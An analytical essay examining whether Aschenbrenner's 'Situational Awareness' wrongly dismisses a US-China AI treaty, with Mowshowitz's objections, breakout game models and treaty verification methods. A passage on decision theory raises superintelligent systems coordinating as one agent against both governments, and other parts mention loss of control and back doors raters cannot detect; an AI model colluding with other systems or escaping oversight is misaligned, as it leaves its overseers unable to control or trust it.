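# Does "Situational Awareness" wrongly assume that the US and China cannot coordinate on AI?

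## Aschenbrenner's case against relying on a treaty with China

*Situational Awareness* is a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expects AI to overtake the best human experts within a few years, and he expects governments to treat it as a weapon once that becomes plain. He wants the United States to reach the most powerful systems well before China does. He dismisses the obvious alternative, a treaty under which both countries slow down, in one paragraph and a footnote. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected the same month that this was too little argument for giving up on cooperation. Aschenbrenner's case is more conditional than its tone suggests, so judging that objection requires reading the case in full.

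Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought to control AI systems smarter than people. By the time his 165-page series appeared, he had founded an investment firm, as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). OpenAI had fired him that spring and told staff that he had leaked information. In the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said managers also held against him a memo warning that foreign spies could steal the company's work, a fear that runs through the whole series.

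Aschenbrenner's forecast starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, defines as AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion between the two, a rapid rise in capability that begins once AI systems can do AI research themselves. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* he imagines the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers where a leading company now has a few hundred people. Because they would all share a limited supply of computing power for experiments, he assumes progress would speed up tenfold rather than a millionfold, which would still fit a decade of advances into a year.

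Such speed worries him because of alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Companies mostly align today's models by having people rate their answers. *IIIc. Superalignment* points out that this stops working when the answer is a million lines of code and no rater can tell whether it contains a back door. He thinks researchers can solve this problem if they have enough time. He therefore accepts that someone may have to slow down at the critical moment, but he doubts that a treaty could provide that time.

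### The argument, premise by premise

Aschenbrenner's reasoning in the chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", can be summarized as five premises, though he does not number them.

1. Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to overpower its rivals, nuclear forces included. His model is the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with 20 to 30 years' advantage in technology destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Superintelligent researchers, he thinks, could push a century of military progress through in under a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be worth what the coalition had in Iraq. Better sensors would find nuclear submarines, and swarms of tiny drones would disable missiles before launch. His confidence varies with the length of the lead. He told Patel he was "pretty confident" about two years.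 That a lead of months could be enough he calls only "plausible", and only if the intelligence explosion is fast.

2. China can compete. In 2024 Chinese firms could already make chips that he judged two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, which a determined state could afford. Electricity he considered the tighter limit, and there China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. American laboratories had better algorithms, an edge he thought might soon equal a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But their security was so poor that China could steal the methods, or simply copy the "weights", the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. All of this supposes that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China, decides to make the effort. He would not bet against it.

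3. A CCP victory could make dictatorship permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a revolt. Robotic forces would obey one leader, and AI systems could watch every citizen for dissent. He lists the party's record, from the deaths under Mao to the camps in Xinjiang and the crushing of Hong Kong, as grounds for expecting the worst. He also says that his objection does not rest on Western values being better: he wants a world that can still discover its mistakes. This premise adds nothing to the claim that a treaty would break down. It sets the price of being wrong about one.

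4. Governments that grasp the danger will also grasp the prize. People who hope for a treaty usually expect fear of losing control of AI to bring the two sides together. Aschenbrenner replies that a government convinced enough to take that fear seriously will be equally convinced that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. He offers this as a point of logic and cites no Chinese official or document for it.

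5. Breakout would therefore be too tempting. Breakout means leaving or secretly violating an agreement in order to reach superintelligence before the other side can respond. Suppose both countries stop just short of AGI that can automate research. Either could restart, run through the intelligence explosion and come out with an advantage the other could never undo. Each knows this about the other, so even a government that would rather keep the bargain has reason to cheat before its rival does.

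An agreement is stable if each side prefers to keep it as long as it expects the other to do the same, and Aschenbrenner claims that a pause on AI would fail this test. Whether it would fail depends mainly on how long a cheater needs to win. If a three-month head start is decisive, the other side may discover the violation too late to respond, but if winning takes two years, it has a good deal of time to notice and react. The argument against a treaty therefore depends most on a short lead being decisive, which is the version of the first premise he is least sure of.

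### Why the Cold War treaties are no guide

The footnote to the treaty passage in *Situational Awareness* addresses the best counterexample. Washington and Moscow agreed to deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals even though they were bitter enemies, which suggests that Washington and Beijing might also reach an agreement.

Aschenbrenner answers that those nuclear cuts left thousands of warheads on each side. He told Patel that the number of weapons fell from roughly 60,000 to 10,000. If one side cheated and built 20,000, the other could still destroy it with 10,000, so the cheater would have spent heavily without becoming safer. A small state that secretly built its first bomb would be a nuisance, but it could not threaten to overwhelm either superpower.

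If the treaty had set the limit at zero, the same violation would have mattered far more, because no other country could have answered the first one to build a handful of bombs. Very low limits therefore reward cheating. Rapid technical change also rewards it, because a crash programme can then produce something the others cannot match. As examples, Aschenbrenner cites arms limits after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleship fleets of five powers. He thinks such limits were destabilising, but leaves the details to a paper of case studies. In the interview he added that, because other European states had disarmed, Germany could quickly overtake them by rushing to build a modern air force, the Luftwaffe.

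On this view, a halt just short of superintelligence would have both defects. Nobody would hold the decisive weapon, and the technology would be advancing faster than aircraft or warships ever did.

His other comparison, to climate treaties, is weaker. He asks how they have gone and remarks that climate looks like a dramatically easier problem. It may be easier, but a country that misses its emissions target saves money without gaining the power to disarm its neighbours. Climate diplomacy is evidence that governments bargain badly over shared costs, but it has little bearing on the risk of breakout from an AI treaty.

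Patel raised a difficulty that the footnote leaves out, which is how each side would verify that the other is keeping an agreement. He suggested that AI might be easier to police than nuclear weapons. Satellites can see a giant data centre, its power use gives it away, and unlike a submarine it cannot move, so a cruise missile could end a violation. Aschenbrenner did not dispute this, but replied that such exposure makes the period more dangerous, because a country about to lose has a strong reason to strike its rival's data centres first. He said the United States might have to protect its own by threatening nuclear war, as it once did for West Berlin. This describes an unrestrained race well, but it doesn't really answer the point about a treaty, because the parties to one would want to be able to see and punish violations.

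### A lead first, then a deal

Aschenbrenner's alternative is a lead-first strategy: secure a clear American lead, then offer China a deal from that position.

Aschenbrenner cares about the size of the lead mainly because of safety. With a two-month lead, he argues, the United States would have no margin. It would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's, and both countries would keep inventing weapons that upset deterrence again before anyone had adjusted to the last ones. If the lead were two years, the United States could "cash in" part of it, for example by halting for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or by moving a large share of its computing power to alignment research. *IV. The Project* describes a case where the alignment measurements look ambiguous and three more months would settle some doubts, but a report has just come in that China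 has stolen the model and is racing ahead. The government could take those three months if its lead were comfortable.

American companies would also have to stop racing one another, which is one reason Aschenbrenner expects, and on balance wants, a government-led project to replace private ones. The American lead depends on protecting the laboratories from theft and building the data centres and power plants in the United States.

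Aschenbrenner would make the offer to China once it is clear to both governments that the United States will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would agree to nonproliferation and common safety norms. *The Project* describes a version for more countries, including dictatorships. They would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on technology with military uses, and the United States would commit not to use superintelligence offensively against them. Aschenbrenner also mentioned to Patel a fixed ratio of computing power that China could hold. He models the offer on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, and on the nonproliferation regime that followed.

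Aschenbrenner wants an agreement with China and thinks China could have reason to keep one, but he rejects an agreement between near-equals. Under the agreement he favors, Beijing would sign because it had lost the AI race, and Washington would offer terms because a cornered China might attack.

Aschenbrenner's plan also has a trust problem. China would give up its only insurance in exchange for a promise that a country with a decisive advantage could break without penalty. When Patel began to ask how the promise could be credible, Aschenbrenner answered that AI systems would help enforce it, but he did not elaborate. The deal would also come too late to cover the most dangerous period. He admits that the incentive for a first strike is greatest before one side has pulled irreversibly ahead, but he would offer the deal only once the outcome is clear.

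### How strong the claim is

Aschenbrenner does not claim that the United States and China cannot coordinate on AI at all. In discussing a treaty, he uses the words "fanciful", "extremely unstable" and "slim", but never "impossible". He limits "extremely unstable" in the same sentence to a tight race during the early phase around superintelligence, and "slim" describes the odds of getting something good enough.

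He also told Patel that much of the series is "primarily descriptive". He said that in an ideal world everyone would cooperate, and that a deal with China "would be nice", but he was predicting what governments will do once they understand the stakes. This defence works well enough for the fourth and fifth premises, but not for the strategy. In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he lists as a core tenet that America must lead, and concludes that the country therefore cannot simply pause. That conclusion is advice, and it depends on his forecast about treaties being right.

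In the same chapter he says he has laid out the single most likely course of events but has almost certainly got important parts wrong. By May 2026 most of his technical forecasts were on track, but most of his political prescriptions had not been acted on, according to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

Aschenbrenner is even less certain about China. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," he writes, and he concedes that the party might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence. In the interview he called China "impenetrable" to him and said he had little sense of how its elite thinks. He was "really uncertain" how seriously it was taking AGI. His best evidence was a second-hand story about a Chinese researcher at a conference, and he did not know whether it was true. This uncertainty is a fair reason for caution, since a government can prepare for a rival's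 hostility without being sure of it. But it is weaker support for the fourth premise, which is a prediction about how the same leadership will weigh danger against advantage.

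## Mowshowitz's objection and the replies to it

Mowshowitz (2024), in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, goes through the Patel interview point by point. He takes the technical forecast as given, thanks Aschenbrenner for his courage and agrees that American laboratories need far tighter security. In a longer response to the whole series, published the same month, he is more confident than Aschenbrenner in the premise that counts most against a treaty, which is that a lead of a few months would be decisive. He thinks this is 90% likely if superintelligence is real, whereas Aschenbrenner had called it only "plausible".

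To defend a treaty, Mowshowitz therefore has to show either that each government could catch the other cheating in time or that neither would want to cheat. He can't argue that a government would gain little by cheating.

### The case for picking up the phone

Like Patel, Mowshowitz points to the size of data centres, and he thinks people have hardly explored how to monitor them, though he admits he has no foolproof plan. He thinks a government's desire to cheat would depend on what it wants the advantage for. A bargain would be very hard to keep if the US and China each hope to dominate the other permanently, but if both are mainly defending themselves, he does not see why they need to fight at all.

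Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that fear alone could break an agreement. A government with no wish to rule China might still restart its programme because it suspected Beijing of restarting first. Defensive motives make a bargain more attractive, but each side would still need proof that the other was keeping it.

Mowshowitz's advice is to "pick up the phone", because nobody can know whether a deal is possible without trying for one. He grants that the attempt may fail. The United States might insist on staying ahead while China demanded equality, domestic politics might block a deal, or there might be no physical way to prevent breakout. He still thinks it would be crazy not to try very hard, given the stakes Aschenbrenner describes. He does not dispute Aschenbrenner's claim that a deal would be nice but tough to get, but he objects that Aschenbrenner has in effect given up on one.

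Mowshowitz suspects that if cooperation proves impossible, the cause is more likely to be American unwillingness than Chinese. His reason, given in his longer response, is that the United States has a history of receiving excellent offers and wrecking them in fits of pique. He names none of these offers, so his view of American intentions is no better documented than Aschenbrenner's view of Chinese intentions.

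Mowshowitz is more persuasive when he complains that Aschenbrenner cites little evidence that China would be more reckless than the US. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner raises this mainly as a possibility, warning that China could steal an American model and reach superintelligence first if it were willing to take less care. Mowshowitz puts the chance that the Americans would be more responsible at 70%, but the chance that the gap would be wide enough to make their conduct plausibly "responsible" at only 30%, which he calls generous. On these estimates, an American victory would probably be safer than a Chinese one but still not safe.

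Mowshowitz also finds it "jarring" that Aschenbrenner is hopeful about cooperating with allies but sees no hope of cooperating with rivals. That contrast is easier to defend than he allows, because the United States shares intelligence with its allies and has kept defence treaties with them for decades. But if a decisive advantage is worth breaking any promise for, allies, like rivals, have reason to worry about an American monopoly.

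### What his probabilities imply

Mowshowitz warns that he holds his estimates loosely. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that there is no good deal the United States could make. He raises this to 80% because a deal takes two parties and Washington might not recognise a good one. Separately, he sees at least a 50% chance that the breakout problem is solvable in theory, once the incentives are clear to everyone.

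These fit together. A deal could hardly be good if breakout were unsolvable, so the chance of solving breakout has to be at least as high as the 40% chance that a good deal exists, and it is. One consistent reading is a 50% chance that breakout is solvable, an 80% chance that a good deal exists if it is, and a 50% chance that both governments then recognise and accept it:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

On this reading, politics and the breakout problem each halve the chance of a deal. Mowshowitz also puts the chance that both governments will understand the situation in time at 70% at most. If his 20% estimate leaves out that risk, the chance of a deal falls to 14% at most. However, he also suspects that a little ignorance might make bargaining easier.

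Twenty per cent is not far from Aschenbrenner's "slim". The two men disagree much more about how to act on a chance of that size.

If talks have a 20% chance of producing a deal, failure is four times as likely as success, so an attempt is worth making if the gain from a deal is more than four times the loss from failed talks. Mowshowitz guesses that the chance of solving alignment is perhaps 40% with several extra years and good conditions, and perhaps 10% with little time. Suppose a deal would provide those years, and that without one the two countries would be in a close race. A 20% chance of a deal then raises the chance of solving alignment from 10% to 16%. But if the United States already had a secure lead that would have provided the same years, and lost it by pausing while it negotiated, the chance would drop from 40% to 16%.

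So the attempt is easy to justify if the United States can talk without halting its own work or handing over technology. A hawk will say this is harder than it sounds, since Beijing could drag out negotiations to catch up and Congress might be slow to fund a race that diplomats were trying to end. Those are real risks of long negotiations, but they are weak reasons not to ask whether Beijing is interested.

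Mowshowitz thinks the US can seek a deal with China and still keep its advantages in the meantime. In late 2025, he wanted to stop Nvidia from selling the B30A, an advanced AI chip, to China, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*.

### A deal offered by the winner

The lead-first strategy depends on a beaten China accepting terms out of self-interest. Mowshowitz replies that China sees its interest very differently. In his view, an offer that kept the United States permanently ahead would humiliate China, and Beijing would have to trust Washington on many points at once. He also doubts that the United States would need the deal if it had already won, except to stop a desperate China from starting a war, but he would still want to try it.

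Mowshowitz cites Taiwan as another sign that Aschenbrenner misreads Chinese motives. He says Aschenbrenner thinks only of the island's chip factories and overlooks China's ordinary nationalist reasons for wanting it. This is unfair, because Aschenbrenner writes in the series that the CCP views taking Taiwan as its destiny.

The humiliation argument is stronger, but proud governments have signed humiliating terms when the alternative was worse. Trust is the bigger obstacle. Aschenbrenner would make his offer before the United States had disarmed China, so Beijing would still have nuclear weapons and some time to use them. It would also have new reason to distrust American promises, because under Aschenbrenner's proposal the United States would have been sabotaging China's data centres. He told Patel that the United States should be working on "a Stuxnet for the Chinese project", a reference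 to the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is an awkward precedent for Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb on those terms. Aschenbrenner could reply that the American lead was never decisive, and that the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb three years later, was right to expect to catch up. But his plan needs a lead so large that China sees no hope of closing it, and American promises are least credible when the lead is that large.

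### Can two governments reason like one?

Mowshowitz suspects that much of the dispute stems from a disagreement about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He thinks Aschenbrenner mostly relies on causal decision theory, under which an agent should consider only what its own action will cause. Under functional decision theory, the agent should also consider that others who reason the same way will reach the same conclusion.

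Causal and functional decision theory recommend different choices when two copies of one computer program, in separate rooms, must each cooperate or cheat. Each copy does better by cheating, whatever the other does. An agent using causal decision theory cheats, because its choice cannot affect what happens in the other room. An agent using functional decision theory sees that both copies will make the same choice, so it cooperates, because both cooperating is better than both cheating.

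Governments are not copies, so the argument depends on how alike they are. Give each side 3 points if both cooperate, 1 if both cheat, 4 for cheating alone and 0 for being the only one to cooperate. Let *p* be the probability that the other side's reasoning leads it to the same choice. Cooperation then wins if

3*p* > *p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must exceed two thirds. These numbers are invented, and they are too gentle for Aschenbrenner's world, where the side that cooperates alone might lose everything. If that outcome scores −10 instead of 0, *p* must exceed 87.5%.

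Washington and Beijing are probably not that similar. Their policies come out of arguments among different officials with different secret information, and an American president cannot bind the next one. The two governments may well act alike because they face similar pressures, but if so, a change in American thinking would not change Chinese thinking.

Mowshowitz also says that people often make arrangements work when basic game theory implies they can't. That is true, but largely because people expect to deal with each other again and can punish cheating. Causal decision theory can explain cooperation under those conditions, so his decision-theory point adds little to the case for a treaty.

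Mowshowitz's objection is a better argument against part of Aschenbrenner's own plan, which relies on opposing AI systems to enforce the eventual deal. Mowshowitz warns that superintelligent systems might work out functional decision theory for themselves and act as if they were a single agent. The systems that were supposed to police each other might then cooperate against both governments.

### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

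Mowshowitz has a more practical worry, that Aschenbrenner's forecast could help make itself come true. If US leaders are convinced that China is bound to cheat, no agreement between the two countries can be stable. He thinks the biggest risk in Aschenbrenner's approach, including the decision to publish, is that it alerts every government and makes cooperation harder.

Aschenbrenner saw some of this danger. He told Patel that he probably wouldn't have talked about espionage if the laboratories had been secure, because he did not want to "wake up the CCP more". He spoke up because he thought China could already steal their secrets easily.

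The series did find influential readers. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) notes that Ivanka Trump reshared it in September 2024, during her father's presidential campaign. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Neither event shows that Aschenbrenner changed policy.

Other critics use the term "securitisation", political scientists' word for presenting something as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears studied ten dangers to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that great powers tend to fail at such problems when they put national survival and rivalry ahead of the common danger. The critics say Aschenbrenner frames superintelligence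 with those same priorities, and they count 31 uses of "national security" in the series and six of "humanity".

The word count is weak evidence, but the critics have a stronger objection to the plan to "cash in" a lead for safety. Aschenbrenner needs officials to accept a six-month halt during an intelligence explosion. Officials who think national survival is at stake may not believe they are ahead, or may refuse to slow down even if they are. In the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb effort had failed.

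The obvious reply is that the rivalry predates "Situational Awareness". One reader of Mowshowitz's response objected that the United States had been treating China as an adversary since about 2010. Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, well before Aschenbrenner published. Mowshowitz himself observes that both American parties agree on beating China, including in AI. Aschenbrenner may still have made talks look pointless to people who already wanted to win, but that effect would be smaller than creating the rivalry, and hard to measure.

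Richard Ngo, who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought a reckless race was far less inevitable than the series suggested. He wrote that the two countries were not yet in a second Cold War, and that leaders under growing stress might come to feel that they were "all riding the same tiger". David Manheim, who works on AI risk, found the series' politics implausible because the government it describes quickly takes over the laboratories for military reasons but never understands that it is likely to lose control of what they build.

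Aschenbrenner's fourth premise, that a government can understand both dangers and still fear its rival more, is meant to answer this objection. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks there is at least a 70% chance that both governments take an approach he would call reckless, or perhaps 50% if the United States could decide how careful to be after seeing what China does.

### Does Aschenbrenner treat the race as forced?

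Mowshowitz sent Aschenbrenner a draft and, after some back and forth, wrote that Aschenbrenner "very much is NOT saying" that a race is inevitable and that the United States should do anything to win it, though it would be easy to read him that way. Mowshowitz's corrected summary of Aschenbrenner's position is essentially the lead-first strategy. It rests on the claims that a close race would almost certainly end badly and that the only way to avoid one is for the American government to take at least loose control of AI development.

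Mowshowitz agrees with much of this, including that a close race is dangerous. He writes that he doesn't know whether government control is the only way to avoid one, and that "this is the question".

The summary shows that Aschenbrenner does not want a race for its own sake. But he wants the US to avoid a close race by getting too far ahead for China to compete, which works only if China fails to keep up. If China responds to an American government project with its own, the plan could produce the race that both men fear. Aschenbrenner can say there is no other way only because he has already ruled out a treaty.

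Aschenbrenner argues in "Situational Awareness" that a treaty would fail because a country could easily break out of it, and he supports this with historical cases. But he does not ask how soon inspectors would notice a violation or what they could do about it, and without that nobody can say whether breakout is easy. He works out the cost of Chinese chips in detail, including the share spent on fabrication, but does no comparable analysis of monitoring. Mowshowitz doesn't fill the gap either, mentioning only "various ways to try and verify things." That is enough to support trying for a deal if the attempt would sacrifice little, but it gives no reason to expect the deal to hold.

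Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more basic disagreement with Aschenbrenner. He accepts that superintelligence may be near, but thinks that nobody is close to controlling it and that whoever builds it first will therefore probably destroy everyone, including themselves. He wants the United States to lead an international alliance to prohibit it. As a first step, he would confine the most advanced work to a limited number of monitored computing clusters. The same rules would apply to every country that signs, and governments would not be exempt. Mowshowitz reports that Aschenbrenner responds to this proposal as he does to any other treaty.

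If Bensinger is right about alignment and both governments believe him, neither would gain by breaking an agreement. A government that shares Aschenbrenner's view that alignment is difficult but solvable with enough time would still be tempted to break it. Mowshowitz is closer to Bensinger on the difficulty, but says he would be thrilled to take Aschenbrenner's plan if its answers to alignment and related problems were 90% likely to work, and would accept substantially lower odds. He also accepts that Aschenbrenner and Bensinger may each be right in criticizing the other's plan, in which case "we probably all die".

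In 2026 Mowshowitz responded to Plan A, a detailed proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors for the United States and China to agree to slow AI development and monitor the world's main sources of computing power. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that the proposal's details deserve serious consideration. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Mowshowitz's figure from 2024 is at the top of that range.

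Friedman also revives the political objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that Washington would reject the concessions that might attract Beijing, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage as containment. The second point counts against Aschenbrenner's offer at least as much as against Plan A. Aschenbrenner does not appear to have publicly discussed a deal with China since 2024.

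## Would either side gain by breaking an agreement?

Whether breakout is too easy depends on how much a government would gain by cheating, how likely the other side is to notice, and how soon. A small game, with numbers that are only illustrative, shows how these factors interact.

Two countries each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 1, losing to the rival is worth 0.2, and a catastrophe in which nobody controls the result is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 0.8, because the world is safe but has to wait for the benefits. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if one country races alone and 30% if both race, because each cuts corners to stay ahead. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

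A country that races alone can expect 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and its rival gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If both race, each can expect

0.7 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.42.

Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 0.9 instead of 0.8 if the other keeps the agreement, and 0.42 instead of 0.18 if the other races. So both race and get 0.42, when each could have had 0.8 if both had kept the agreement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly what Aschenbrenner means when he calls an agreement unstable.

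Now suppose alignment is harder, so that the risks are 40% and 60%.

| | Risks of 10% and 30% | Risks of 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Race alone | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Both race | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Hold back while the other races | 0.18 | 0.12 |

If a country expects its rival to hold back, it now does better by holding back too, so the agreement is stable. But if it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because its payoff is 0.24 from racing and 0.12 from holding back. This is a trust dilemma, and with these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5% likely to do the same.

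Whether either side would gain by breaking an agreement therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is. In this game, the incentive to cheat disappears once the risk of racing alone passes 20%. But if Beijing puts the risk at 40% and Washington at 10%, Washington still has an incentive to cheat, and Beijing has reason to expect that it will.

Detection can keep an agreement stable even at the lower risks. Suppose the other side catches a cheater in time with probability *d* and responds by racing. Cheating then yields 0.9 − 0.48*d*, which is less than the 0.8 from complying once *d* exceeds about 21%. Inspectors could therefore miss nearly four cheats in five and still deter cheating, because a successful cheat gains only 0.1 while a failed one loses 0.38.

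That result is fragile because it depends on the terms of the agreement as much as on the quality of inspection. If a government values mutual restraint at only 0.5, perhaps because the agreement freezes it in second place, *d* has to exceed about 83%.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) solved a fuller version in which both countries also pay for monitoring. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. An attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, so this level of monitoring offers little protection against a government that misjudges its chances. Mutual racing also remains stable in Gan's game, so monitoring makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee that the countries will choose it.

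### Do the dangers of a race make restraint safe?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons against it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage and that governments know it. A race brings three dangers. The country that is behind might strike first, as Aschenbrenner also fears. A country might lose control of a system that can defeat any army, because the sudden jump in capability that produces a decisive advantage leaves little time for alignment. And whoever commands the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so the United States might lose the democracy it was racing to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would cheat only if it expected the other to.

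But they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and in the game above that likelihood determines which dilemma the countries face. Their payoff table assumes the answer. It gives each country 10 if both cooperate and only 2 if it defects alone (reading the column player's payoff first, the only order that fits their text). With a gap that large, a country should cooperate if it sees even a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

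In another of their examples, however, the United States chooses to race. It thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it races. To change that decision, an agreement would need verification that cuts the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

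Their argument about war is stronger, because it holds even if alignment is easy. In the first version of the game, an 11% chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe would cancel the gain from racing alone. But a rival can attack only a project it knows about, so the danger of war deters an open race better than a secret one. Their argument about the danger to democracy is weaker in Beijing, where the Communist Party already holds power without elections.

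In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) fix the risk of catastrophe at 15% if the winner has raced, and vary how bad the catastrophe is. Suppose two countries are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is achievable. Under their formulas, a mutual pause is then stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both measured against losing without a catastrophe. Above about 8.9 times, a country would pause even if its rival raced.

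When one country is ahead, the country behind must fear the risk more than the leader does before it will hold back, because in this model safe development continues during a pause and the leader will probably win. That is a problem for any agreement that preserves an American lead, since China would have less reason than the US to keep it. The model also has only one round and a fixed risk, so its thresholds can't be used to predict when real governments would break an agreement.

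### What could inspectors check?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by Bensinger's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed treaty text. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some models had already exceeded, and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. Enforcing this would require counting new chips, finding old ones and checking what the chips are doing.

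Counting new chips is the easiest part of verifying an agreement because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Dutch firm ASML builds all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of those chips, and three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. Chinese factories making weaker chips would still need inspectors.

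A registry could then track each chip from factory to data centre. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 methods for readiness and thinks this one needs engineering work but no new science. The same goes for checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers, which would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would still leave about a million unexplained, which could be enough for a large secret project.

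Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size. A 1-megawatt centre's equipment resembles a hotel's. One open-source image classifier found every centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

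Power use is another possible sign of a violation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, though a government could generate that power off the public grid. Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as usable now. Such monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published its false-alarm rate.

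With declared training runs, inspectors know where the chips are but have to confirm what the chips are computing. One approach is for the developer to save snapshots of the model during training, along with a record of the data, so that inspectors can rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and see whether they get the same result. Another is to put a meter on the chip that counts operations. Ansari thinks both need more research, and cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would then take another four years to spread widely.

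In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose combining six sources of evidence so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical measures until research advances.

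Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a recording device that both sides could trust, but the design lacks detail and covers only clusters a country has declared.

The human sources need little new technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a spy agency could watch for any who change jobs or disappear from view. How well this works depends on how many people a secret project needs and how loyal they are.

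Physical inspections are also ready to use. If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is computing, they can have it switched off and check that it stays off. A halt is therefore easier to verify today than an agreement that lets data centres run but forbids certain kinds of training. But switching off commercial AI services is expensive, which makes restraint less attractive and, as in the 0.5 version of the game, raises the standard that detection has to meet.

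### How much time would the other side have?

A hawk can accept all of this and still say that inspectors would be too late. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold a year, according to Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Satellites could spot the facility needed today, but the one needed in four years would look like an ordinary building, such as a hotel.

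Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training, but satellites can't detect new ideas.

A side that cheated also wouldn't need to keep all its AI chips in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small, but the method is improving.

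The hawk's best point is that the pause could start slightly too late, when a cheater would already have automated researchers and would only have to run them in secret. Scher and colleagues also see this danger and want to stop well before that point, but they admit that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will acquire dangerous capabilities.

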